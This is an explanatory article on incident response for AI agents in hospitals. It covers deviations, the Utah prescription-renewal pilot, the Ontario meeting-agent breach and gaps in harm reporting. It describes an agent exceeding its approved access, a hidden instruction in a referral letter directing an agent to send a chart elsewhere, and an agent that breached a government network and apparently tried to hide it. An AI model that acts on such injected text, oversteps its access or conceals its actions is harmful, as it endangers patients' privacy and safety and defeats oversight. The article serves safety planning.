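# Incident response for AI agents in hospitals and health systems

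## AI agents in hospitals and what counts as a deviation

Incident response for AI agents in health care means noticing when an agent acts outside its approved limits, stopping it, keeping care running, repairing any harm and deciding whether to restart it. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans tasks and carries them out through other systems without a human directing every step. In a hospital, the most important of those systems is usually the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patient records, orders and messages. Health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management) already use agents to contact patients, move appointments and route support tickets, and a company in Utah is testing one that renews prescriptions.

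Hospitals had procedures for computer break-ins, clinical mistakes and faulty equipment long before they had AI agents. An agent can cause problems that resemble any of these, but it acts at software speed, under a valid login, and often with nobody watching each action. Whether the existing procedures are enough depends on what an agent is and what counts as a deviation.

### Agents, prediction tools and chatbots

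When a patient's kidneys are starting to fail, a prediction tool might estimate a 30% risk of acute kidney injury within two days, but a nurse or doctor has to see the estimate and act on it. A chatbot can explain the risk if someone asks. An agent with the right access could order a repeat blood test, message the pharmacist about a drug that strains the kidneys, and check the next morning whether anyone had replied.

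Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, make the same distinction, based on function rather than algorithm. In their account, predictive models give estimates at single points in time but don't initiate actions, older decision-support software issues alerts from fixed rules, and chatbots lack lasting goals and the authority to act. The same language model can run in a chatbot or an agent, depending on what the hospital has connected it to.

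Their full definition also requires the agent to watch patient data continuously and learn from outcomes. Much of what researchers call an agent would not meet it. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents built on large language models and found that about 92% had no way of starting work in response to an event. For incident response, it is enough to ask whether the software changes something outside itself without a person directing each step, because unapproved changes are what hurt patients, even when the software doesn't learn.

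Hospitals and vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026) lists two "agents" at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey. One helps nurses in neonatal intensive care find policies and best practices; the other analyses trends in lab values and generates recommendations for preventive care. If a clinician reads the result and then acts, the first is a search tool and the second is a prediction tool. Some hospitals use the label to decide how much scrutiny a tool gets. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Becker's Hospital Review reports, departments make many of their own decisions about AI, but agentic behaviour is one of the triggers for escalating a proposal for further review.

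### What hospitals use agents for, and how many do

AI agents in hospitals currently do mostly administrative work. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, runs an agent that triages every incoming IT ticket. Its chief information officer told Becker's Hospital Review that the agent had handled over 150,000 tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or about 1,000 tickets a day and eight minutes saved per ticket. Intermountain's call-centre AI agents also cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments.

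Agents that deal with patients' health are fewer and more tentative. HonorHealth in Arizona uses them for follow-up after discharge and testing before surgery, but only in the departments that tried them first. Emory has agents that remind discharged patients to fill their prescriptions and take their medicines, and others that support home blood-pressure monitoring and pass worrying readings to a person. An executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago described high-stakes clinical use as "still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. These accounts come from executives describing their own programmes, who gave figures for hours and volume but not for errors.

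Errors by agents that do administrative work can also harm patients. An agent that cancels the wrong appointment may cancel a chemotherapy session. If an agent sends a ticket about a broken link between the laboratory and the EHR to the wrong queue, the ticket can sit there while results fail to reach the ward.

It is hard to determine how many health systems have deployed AI agents. The most prominent recent figures come from a survey of 250 US leaders responsible for identity security and AI strategy, which the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for Imprivata, a company that sells access-management software. Pennic (2026) writes in *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* that 28% of respondents reported agents in production, 44% reported pilots or proofs of concept, and 21% planned to deploy within a year. Seventy-two percent said that people in their organisations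 at least occasionally deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval.

Imprivata sells a product for controlling what agents can access, so it benefits from a high figure. That is a reason to read the survey's wording closely, but not to discard the results. A single unapproved tool in a year is enough to answer yes to the 72% question, and the tool need not be an agent. A doctor who pastes notes into a consumer chatbot would presumably count. Later accounts tend to omit the qualifier, and *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the 72% without it. Two other results from the same survey, reported by Pennic, are harder to discount: 86% of the leaders felt confident they could fully control agents' actions, but only 17% thought their existing identity and access management systems would be adequate without adaptation.

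Microsoft and the Health Management Academy got very different results from senior executives at US provider organisations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* (2026), 43% were piloting or testing agents, but only 3% had any in live workflows, and a third had no plans to explore them in the next year or two. Microsoft also sells AI agents, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the gap. Timing is probably part of the reason, since the Microsoft findings came out about eight months earlier. Security officers and senior executives may also mean different things by "agent".

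Other surveys don't establish how many health systems run agents in live work. Deloitte found that 61% of healthcare technology leaders were "building or implementing" agent projects, but that figure includes projects still being built, and *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment*, from Becker's Hospital Review, notes that half of the 100 respondents worked for health plans. A whitepaper that the Missouri Rural Health Information Center lists as *New CIO Report* (2026) reports that 4% of health systems have scaled AI of any kind with measurable outcomes. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*, Hughes (2026) reports that a Google Cloud executive blames unpredictable costs and technical complexity for the difficulty of getting past pilots. The safest reading is that a minority of US health systems run agents in live work and many more are testing them,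 but the two direct estimates of that minority differ by a factor of about nine.

### Configured behaviour, deviation and incident

An agent's configured behaviour is what the health system has approved it to do: its tasks, permissions, limits and rules for handing work to a person. A deviation is any action, or failure to act, that falls outside the configured behaviour, whether or not it harms anyone.

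An incident is a deviation that caused harm or could have, and it triggers the response process. A near miss is an incident that someone catches before it reaches or harms a patient. If an agent is allowed to text patients until 8 p.m. and sends an appointment reminder at 8:05, that deviation is worth logging but is probably not an incident. If the agent texts one patient's test result to another patient, that is an incident even if the recipient deletes the message unread.

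The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out an AI system's configured behaviour in writing. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It lets the company Doctronic use its AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The system may process 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals, but only of medicines that are on an attached list and that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It may not start a new prescription or change a treatment plan. Before renewing, it must query Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between prescribers and pharmacies. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

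Someone with the records could check compliance with nearly all of those rules after the fact. A good limit can be checked this way, whereas one such as "renew routine prescriptions safely" leaves people arguing after an event about whether there was a deviation at all. Breaking the Utah terms could also expose the company to enforcement, because the state's licensing division agreed to forgo it only as long as the company abides by them.

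### Kinds of deviation

The hospital examples below are invented except where a source appears.

- Exceeding permissions. A scheduling agent with approval to read appointment slots opens a patient's psychiatric notes while rebooking a visit. The EHR may well allow this, because what the hospital has approved and what the login permits are often different things.
- Acting on the wrong patient. Two women with the same name have cardiology visits in the same week, and the agent cancels the visit of the one who never called.
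- Writing wrong content. The agent has the right patient and the right task, but its discharge message gives "twice a day" where the order has "once". Tools that only generate text have this problem already: Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses* relays accounts of hospitals that paused or limited generative AI after inaccurate or unhelpful output.
- Failing to hand over to a human. A home-monitoring agent logs a blood pressure of 210 over 120, thanks the patient and alerts nobody. Here the deviation is the thing that didn't happen, so no wrong entry exists for anyone to find.
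- Changing after an update. The vendor replaces the underlying model, and an agent that used to check for a recent lab result before renewing thyroid medicine stops checking. Nobody at the hospital touched a setting.
- Following hostile input. Agents read messages and documents as part of their work, and an outsider can hide instructions in that text, for example a line in a referral letter that directs the agent to send the whole chart to an outside address.
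- Running without approval. A department signs up for an agent on its own, or a staff member connects a personal one to hospital systems. With no configured behaviour to stay within, everything it does there is a deviation.

The list deliberately includes both what went wrong (permissions, patient, content and hand-over) and how it happened (an update, hostile input and a missing approval). Many events need to be described in both ways.

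Bettelheim recounts a 2024 case in Ontario that fits more than one kind of deviation. A meeting agent made by the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation list, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The agent did roughly what its maker designed it to do, but the hospital had not approved it, and it disclosed patient information to people with no right to it.

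Hostile input has a less dramatic record so far. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who deliberately attacked the state's renewal system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That judgment may not apply to patients with substance use disorders who try to manipulate such systems to get medicines, a concern mentioned in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

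Hospitals may be worst placed to notice changes that follow an update. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned that once a health system has adopted a tool, vendors may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). Research prototypes offer little help, since about 98% of the studies in the review by Vatsal and colleagues had no mechanism for detecting or countering drift, a change in performance or behaviour over time. The studies date from October 2023 to June 2025, and commercial products may do better, but the figure suggests that builders have left the problem to others.

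### What is not a deviation

Some events look like deviations and need a different repair.

In a system outage, the agent or the EHR it depends on is down. Work stops, staff can usually see that it has stopped, and hospitals have downtime procedures for this. By contrast, an agent that silently skips one patient in fifty is still running, and its dashboard shows a green light. This failure to act counts as a deviation.

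An agent can repeat a clinician's error. If a doctor prescribes ten times the intended dose and the agent later renews the prescription unchanged, the agent may have stayed within every limit. The patient is still in danger, and the event belongs in the hospital's ordinary review of prescribing errors. It would be a deviation if the agent was configured to check for implausible doses and skipped the check.

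An agent that follows a bad configuration is the hardest case to distinguish from a deviation. Suppose the team that set up a home-monitoring agent typed 200 instead of 180 as the systolic pressure at which it must alert a nurse. The agent then sends no alert for a patient with a reading of 190. It has not deviated, and restoring an earlier version of the model would not fix the problem, because the mistake is in the approved settings. The hospital still has to stop the agent and find the patients it missed, but the people who wrote and approved the number have to correct it.

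An agent can follow its protocol and still disagree with a clinician, so disagreement alone doesn't prove a deviation either. TechTarget reports that in the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. They judged 31% of the hand-overs overcautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that makes about 65 renewals that a physician would have delayed to get more information and about 87 hand-overs that a physician thought unnecessary. The agent may have followed its protocol in all 152 cases. If so, the disagreements are evidence about the protocol, and logging them as deviations would make real deviations harder to find.

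During an event, staff don't yet know what caused the deviation. A wrong dose on a pharmacist's screen looks the same whether it came from a doctor's earlier mistake, a bad setting or last night's update. Identifying the cause matters for the repair, but it can't be a condition for starting the response.

### An invented renewal agent

The agent and numbers in the following worked example are invented.

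A health system uses an agent to renew 2,000 prescriptions every day. Under its configured behaviour, the agent may renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, must pass anything doubtful to a clinician, and may never change a dose. For months it changes no doses. Then the vendor installs an update, and from that day the agent changes the dose in 0.5% of renewals, or ten a day, and handles the other 1,990 correctly.

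Each of the ten altered doses is a deviation from the moment the agent writes it. Each is also an incident, because a wrong dose could harm someone, and it is a near miss if a pharmacist spots the change before the patient takes a tablet. Of the kinds described above, this is an agent writing wrong content after an update. A patient who should take 10 milligrams of a blood-pressure drug gets a bottle of 20-milligram tablets with a label that looks correct, and may reasonably assume the doctor chose that dose.

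The real pilot in Utah has had no reported incident like this. About three months after it went live, the state's office said it knew of no serious safety incidents. At that stage a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, whereas the invented agent works without that check.

### Three traditions of response

A hospital that writes a response plan for agents will borrow from three existing practices, and the invented agent shows where each runs out.

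In computer-security incident response, IT security teams prepare for intrusions, detect and contain them, remove their cause, restore the systems and review what happened. This approach suits agents well because security teams cut off a suspicious account before they investigate it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, has begun to extend the approach to agents. According to Imprivata (2026), which sells a relevant product, the council recommends treating agents as a new category of insider, with managed credentials, a baseline of normal behaviour and restricted access to the EHR.

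That would help against a hijacked agent or an outside one, such as the OpenAI agent that, in an account Bettelheim attributes to the Cloud Security Alliance, breached non-public parts of an Australian government network this summer while researching health spending. But the invented agent uses its own login, opens only the charts it should and writes to the same field it writes to 2,000 times a day. Security monitoring looks at access and traffic, and both are normal. Even if the security team shuts the agent down, restoring the software does not help the patient who has been taking a double dose since Tuesday.

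Medical-device vigilance works across hospitals. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and hospitals have their own reporting duties. A faulty product can be corrected or recalled everywhere at once. This system would suit the case of the vendor's update if the update had gone to forty health systems.

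But it covers only devices, and many agents may not legally be devices. Software that books appointments probably isn't one. Even software that renews prescriptions may not be. In January 2026 the FDA told Politico that the Utah programme fell outside its regulatory purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A former chief counsel of the agency thinks it could still change course.

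Utah's contract fills part of the gap. Doctronic must send the state monthly figures and samples, and must report any user complaint and any adverse health outcome from a renewal that it becomes aware of. The duty to report complaints and adverse outcomes would not cover a changed dose that drew no complaint and made nobody visibly ill. Vigilance is also meant to find faults in the product, whereas a fault in one hospital's settings exists only at that hospital.

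Patient-safety event review, the practice clinical staff know best, is the one that starts from the patient. After someone files a report, a team interviews the people involved, reconstructs the sequence of events, looks for causes in staffing, design and procedure, and recommends changes. The first step to fail with an agent is the interview. A language model can generate an explanation of what it did last week, but that explanation is not evidence of what happened, and the vendor may have replaced that version of the model since. The reviews are also too slow, since they typically take up one event at a time over several weeks. The hypothetical agent would alter another 420 doses during a six-week review if nobody switched it off. Reviews also begin only after someone files a report, which often doesn't happen for events involving AI.

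## What waiting for reports of harm misses

Reactive governance is oversight that begins only when someone reports a problem or harm. Hospitals practice it when they launch an agent and rely on the existing incident form to catch its mistakes, though few would call it their policy. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies and described AI governance in US hospitals as fragmented and reactive.

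The argument against relying on reports is that patients rarely know an agent was involved, so they can't report it. Staff see the error but attribute it to something else. Each error looks isolated because nobody sees more than one or two of them. Updates change the agent's behaviour, and nobody tells the staff who work with it. The agent also quickly repeats the same fault for as long as the hospital waits. Some of these claims are supported by measurements, while others rest mostly on expert opinion.

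### Patients don't know, and staff blame something else

Patients and their families are typically the first to notice harm, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). But the AI tools that health systems use are largely invisible to patients. If an agent doubles the strength of a woman's blood-pressure tablets, she can tell her doctor that she feels dizzy, but she won't know to mention the agent if she has never heard of it.

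AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, recommends that hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care, and acknowledges that this doesn't always happen. Telling them would help only partly, because patients can't recognise a deviation without also knowing what the agent should have done.

Researchers who test AI tools also often depend on patients to report harm. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 11 studies had planned structured monitoring for adverse events, and those two relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects or on standard questionnaires. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians overrode the AI.

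Staff are better placed than patients to report harm from an agent, but they need a reason to suspect it. Joyce and colleagues warn that gaps in training and communication, along with clinicians' varying trust in AI, can lead staff to under-report events or attribute them to the wrong cause. Their warning is informed opinion based on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, and they did not count how often this happens.

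The best count of the harm that hospitals miss covers harm of every kind. Inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that when the inspectors asked the hospitals about these events, 154 hospitals answered about 266 of them. Of those 266 events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' incident-reporting and surveillance systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded.

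OR Manager (2025) reports that 20% of the hospitals explained that they couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying illness, and 16% that they had no protocol for reporting it. If a nurse can't tell a drug reaction from the disease the drug was meant to treat, she is unlikely to trace the reaction to a prescription renewal that an AI agent wrote two weeks earlier.

Hospitals didn't always respond to the harm events they captured, either. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* notes that hospitals failed to investigate some of these events. The office's *Adverse Events* page says that hospitals investigated few of them and made improvements after even fewer. The office's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required external reports for 15 of the 94 captured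 events, and that hospitals had sent 5.

Errors that staff notice can still look isolated. Suppose the invented renewal agent's ten wrong doses a day are spread across 25 clinics. Each clinic sees one every two and a half days, on average, and different people may deal with each. A pharmacist who spots a changed dose assumes the doctor intended it, and the doctor assumes a colleague did. Both explanations are sensible for a single case, and the pattern is visible only in the clinics' combined records.

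### A search that found no mention of AI

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a nationwide health system for military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff use them to draft clinical notes and summarise care. A person has to copy the output into the record, but these chatbots test the hospital's reporting system in much the same way as an agent would.

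The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

It is hard to believe that there were no reports because the chat tools hadn't contributed to any safety event. Even then, someone would probably have blamed AI by mistake. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Clinicians at the VA may well have corrected most such errors, but each corrected error is a near miss, which the reporting system is also supposed to record.

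The more likely explanation is that people who file reports don't mention the AI. The reporting form had no category for it. The VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 to add one to the drop-down list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The centre's AI lead told inspectors that a patient safety manager might file an event by its outcome and never identify the AI's part in it. For example, a wrong drug in an AI-drafted note would correctly be recorded as a medication error.

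No one could work backwards from the records either, because the VA could not identify which notes staff had written with AI. An earlier memo, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had warned that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and so could not detect patterns.

Given the search results, an empty incident log at the VA was no evidence of safety, and a hospital with a similar form should assume the same about its own log. The search doesn't show how many AI-related events the VA has had.

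### Reports without a denominator

Regulators collect reports about medical devices across hospitals, which should make patterns easier to see. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarizes research on these reports. Among 266 reports on devices that use machine learning (coincidentally also the number of HHS events), 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for care delivery and 4% described near misses.

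That 16% is a share of reports, so it doesn't show how often using the devices leads to harm. The reports don't include how many times clinicians used them, and forty-odd harmful events would be alarming in ten thousand uses but reassuring in a hundred million. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that the reports rarely separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user.

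These reports also describe four times as many harms as near misses, even though Joyce and colleagues point out that near misses often occur more frequently than events that hurt someone. Presumably, most near misses that could have served as early warnings never reached the regulator.

Studies that count uses as well as errors have quite different findings. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a deployment in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where reviewers examined 1,469 encounters and found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Sixty-seven of those recommendations ended up in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators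 attributed to the tool.

Reviewers found many harmful recommendations by looking for them, but the trial suggests that most such recommendations don't lead to measurable injuries. That finding may not apply to the invented renewal agent, which writes the prescription itself. In Kenya, a clinician stood between the model and the patient and could catch some of its errors, though not all.

### Updates reset the record

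Months without a complaint give staff good reason to trust an agent, but only the version they have been watching. Joyce and colleagues say frequent software updates are one reason AI-related events are hard to track, because an update can change the risks. They also advise hospitals to require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patient safety, which suggests that vendors don't always do so.

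Updates are common even among closely regulated products. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices on the US market in which 44.9% had undergone software-version updates. One of the VA's chat tools also changed. Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors reviewed them, but by the time the inspectors published, the VA had told them that web search was on in Copilot Chat. Web access brings in current information but also any misleading text on a page, so findings about the tool from the winter may not hold in the summer.

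A tool's behaviour can also change without an update. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research finding that a predictive model the VA had deployed nationally produced more false positives over time. Gradual changes like this are especially unlikely to prompt a report, because the tool doesn't stop working on any particular day.

### What the delay costs

The cost of waiting is simple to calculate:

Patients affected = wrong actions per day × days until someone stops the agent.

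In this example with invented numbers, the renewal agent writes ten wrong doses a day among its 2,000 renewals, each for a different patient, and staff notice and report 2% of the wrong doses. The first report then comes after 50 wrong doses on average (1 ÷ 0.02), which takes five days. If the safety team needs two more days to triage the report and switch the agent off, another 20 patients get a wrong dose, bringing the total to 70.

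The 2% is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites a figure of over 95% for adverse events in medical records that never reach official records, which would put the reporting rate under 5%. Hospitals reported a much higher share of events in the HHS survey, but those events had already harmed patients in the hospital, whereas a changed dose can go unnoticed in a patient's home.

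The table shows how the total depends on the reporting rate. The last column gives the total if staff file the first two reports as ordinary prescribing errors and no one suspects the agent until the third. Both totals include the 20 patients affected during triage.

| Share of wrong renewals that staff report | Wrong renewals before the first report (average) | Total if one report is enough | Total if it takes three |
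|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 2% | 50 | 70 | 170 |
| 1% | 100 | 120 | 320 |

These figures are averages, and a single incident can differ widely from them. At a 2% reporting rate, there is a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that the first 50 wrong renewals produce no report, and about a 10% chance that the first report comes only after 114 of them, more than 11 days in. The calculation also assumes that people report a wrong dose on the day the agent writes it. If patients finish a week of old tablets before opening the new bottle, the average total rises from 70 wrong renewals to 140.

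The number of patients affected before the first report depends on the reporting rate, not on speed. A clinician who makes the same mistake at the same rate as the agent, but renews 40 prescriptions a day, writes one wrong dose every five days. The first report of her mistake also comes after 50 wrong renewals on average, although she takes 250 working days to get there. Speed does affect how many wrong doses follow the report. During two days of triage, the clinician adds less than one wrong dose and the agent adds 20. An agent ten times as busy would reach its first report within half a day and then add 200 during triage.

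Raising the reporting rate from 2% to 5% would spare 30 patients, and cutting triage from two days to an hour or two would spare nearly 20. A daily comparison of each renewed dose with the previous one would do more than both together, because it could expose the fault after about ten patients without anyone having to notice or complain.

### The Ontario meeting agent

The Ontario case is a real example, in which a meeting agent from the company Otter sent patients' information to a hospital mailing list. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario gives the dates in a letter to the unnamed hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025). The commissioner calls the software a transcription tool, while Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, calls it agentic. Scassa's description seems right, since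 nobody directed the software's individual steps.

A physician left the hospital in June 2023. While he worked there, he had used his personal email address for a meeting group, against hospital policy. The meeting's organiser didn't remove him from the invitation when he left, so it stayed in his personal calendar. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device, and the tool could read that calendar.

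On 23 September 2024 the tool used the old link to join an online meeting where hospital physicians were discussing patients with liver disease, and recorded it without notice. The transcript included the names, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment details of seven inpatients. The hospital learned of the recording when the tool automatically emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript after the meeting.

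The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't respond to that request. On 17 December, 85 days after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the seven patients. The other two had died. When the commissioner's office wrote its letter in October 2025, more than a year after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter had deleted anything.

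Two precautions would almost certainly have prevented the breach: removing the physician from the invitation when he left, and enforcing the hospital's existing rule about work email addresses, so that his access to the invitation would have ended with his hospital account. Evidently nothing had made the meeting group follow that rule.

A third measure, which the commissioner's office recommends, is a virtual lobby where the host must approve each participant. This would have worked if the host had recognised the tool and refused it, but a busy host who admits everyone on the list would have let it in. The office claims only that a lobby would make such an event less likely.

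Some of the hospital's later measures would not have stopped this breach. It configured a firewall to block AI transcription tools for people on its premises, but the former physician's tool ran on his own account and device. It also added AI to its privacy training, but he had left in 2023 and could not have taken it. Both measures may prevent other breaches by current staff.

Other steps would only have reduced the exposure. The commissioner's office faulted the hospital for relying on the former physician to contact Otter and recommended that its privacy office do so directly and immediately in future. It also told the hospital to delete the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had left. Taken on the first day, these steps might have limited who read the transcript and how long Otter kept it, but the email would still have contained seven patients' details.

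The security gap had existed for 15 months before the meeting. A system that waits for reports of harm could not have caught it during that time, because an old calendar entry doesn't harm anyone until something uses it. The hospital was also lucky to find out when it did, since the physicians might never have known if the tool had sent its summary only to the account holder. An agent's activity may be much harder to detect than it was here. In the Australian government breach that Bettelheim describes, the agent appeared to try to hide what it had done.

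### The case for reacting

One serious argument for a lighter, more reactive approach is that nobody can foresee every way an agent will fail. This is true, and hospitals need a good reporting system however much they test before launch. Reporting can also improve. TechTarget notes that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events in the HHS inspectors' 2012 report and 49% in the 2025 report. Part of that drop may reflect a broader count, since the later figure includes surveillance systems as well as incident reports. The inspectors also call their recent results similar to those of a decade earlier.

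A hospital can prepare for a failure without foreseeing it. In Ontario, removing people from meetings when they left would have kept out both the former colleague and the transcription agent reading his calendar, even if nobody had imagined an agent doing that. A check that doses haven't changed works whether the cause is an update, a bad setting or a hostile message. Unforeseen failures are a reason to keep collecting reports and to have a way to stop the agent without understanding the fault.

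Another argument is that heavy review delays useful tools. VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". A 2025 White House budget office memorandum supported this approach by telling agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that inhibit innovation. Delay can hurt patients. If a tool removes risks in 8% of encounters, as reviewers judged in Kenya, patients go without that benefit while the tool is under review.

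The evidence doesn't settle how much review is worth having. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention a 2026 review that counted 77 organisational frameworks for governing healthcare AI, and conclude that there is still limited evidence that governance itself reduces patient harm. That is not enough to support a claim that a longer approval process saves lives.

The VA's own practice weakens its leaders' argument, though. The same memorandum requires safeguards in proportion to risk, and the VA applied them to an AI scribe that listens to visits and drafts notes, testing it before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. It exempted the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines, even though 56 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app were for writing clinical notes. The VA gave two tools that do similar work very different scrutiny because it had classified them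 differently. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for their report, and it was evidently still useful when they tested their prompts and checked the output against the originals.

Proportionate review can also be fairly light. At Bryan Health, a health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, a working group first decides whether a proposed AI tool needs full review. If it does, five specialist groups each apply a 12-question assessment, for at most 60 questions in total. The white paper doesn't report how long the process takes or what it has caught, so the example illustrates a design without showing that it works.

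Fixing problems afterwards isn't quick either. The inspectors sent the VA their first warning in January 2026. By May the department had accepted their recommendations, one only in principle, and was aiming to complete the work by April 2027. Staff may keep using the tools in the meantime.

The argument about small hospitals is the hardest to answer, because a rural hospital can't be expected to run five review groups. Conteh and colleagues identify differences in governance capacity as one of four critical gaps in US oversight, and Joyce and colleagues warn of a growing "AI divide" between health systems. Bettelheim reports that rural hospitals and clinics with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI most and be especially vulnerable to its failures. The VA Office of Inspector General reported that even the VA's National AI Institute had only three staff.

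Waiting for reports of harm may be enough for low-risk tools. Joyce and colleagues accept that these tools can be monitored through simple user feedback and periodic reviews, which is close to a reactive approach. If an agent sends a request for a new printer to the wrong queue, the person who requested it will complain, and that complaint is an adequate safeguard.

If a small hospital waits for reports of harm before checking an agent's prescription renewals, it still has to do the work, but at a worse time. In the invented example, the agent processes 14,000 renewals in the seven days before someone stops it, and the hospital then has to find the 70 wrong ones and contact every patient. A hospital that can't spare someone to check a daily list of changed doses will struggle even more with that search, and could reasonably decide not to let an agent renew prescriptions yet.

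## Naming an owner and setting the agent's limits before launch

Before an agent goes live, a health system has to decide who is responsible for it, what it may do, when it must pass work to a person, and what staff will do if it goes wrong. Existing approval processes for AI may not require these decisions. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), academic medical centres mostly designed their governance frameworks for AI that advises, so the frameworks cover validating a model's output and showing it to clinicians. A clinician who acts on an advisory tool's output is responsible for that action, but when an agent renews a prescription, nobody has that responsibility unless the hospital assigns it.

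### The inventory

A hospital can't appoint an owner for an agent it doesn't know about, so it first needs a searchable inventory of every AI tool in use. Joyce and colleagues recommend recording each tool's purpose, its intended users, its conditions of use and the person accountable for it. For agents, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) adds the identities they log in under, their permissions and a baseline of their normal behaviour.

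Registration only covers the tools that people declare. The council suggests finding the rest by checking network traffic to known AI services, computers under unusually heavy load, lists of installed software, and exceptions that IT has granted. It also warns that AI can arrive without a purchase, for example when an EHR vendor turns on a new feature or a medical device gets one through a firmware update. These searches can show that something is calling an AI service, but somebody still has to ask the department whether it is a chatbot or an agent that can rewrite the clinic schedule. The searches would have missed the Ontario transcription agent because it ran on a former physician's own device.

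For agents, a list of the accounts that can write to the EHR is probably a better place to start. An agent needs such an account to change a patient's record, even if it uses an employee's. An account that writes 2,000 prescriptions a day, or is active at 4 a.m. every day, is unlikely to be used only by a person.

The list has to cover the whole organisation even if departments choose their own tools. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, warn that buying AI separately leaves gaps in safety oversight. A shared list solves much of that problem and still lets departments choose.

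### Why a committee can't be the owner

The named owner is the person answerable for one agent, with authority to stop it. Many health systems assign AI oversight to a committee. This works well for some decisions, such as whether to adopt a tool, which can usually wait for the next meeting and benefit from many kinds of expertise. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, has a committee of 25 people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. It has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*.

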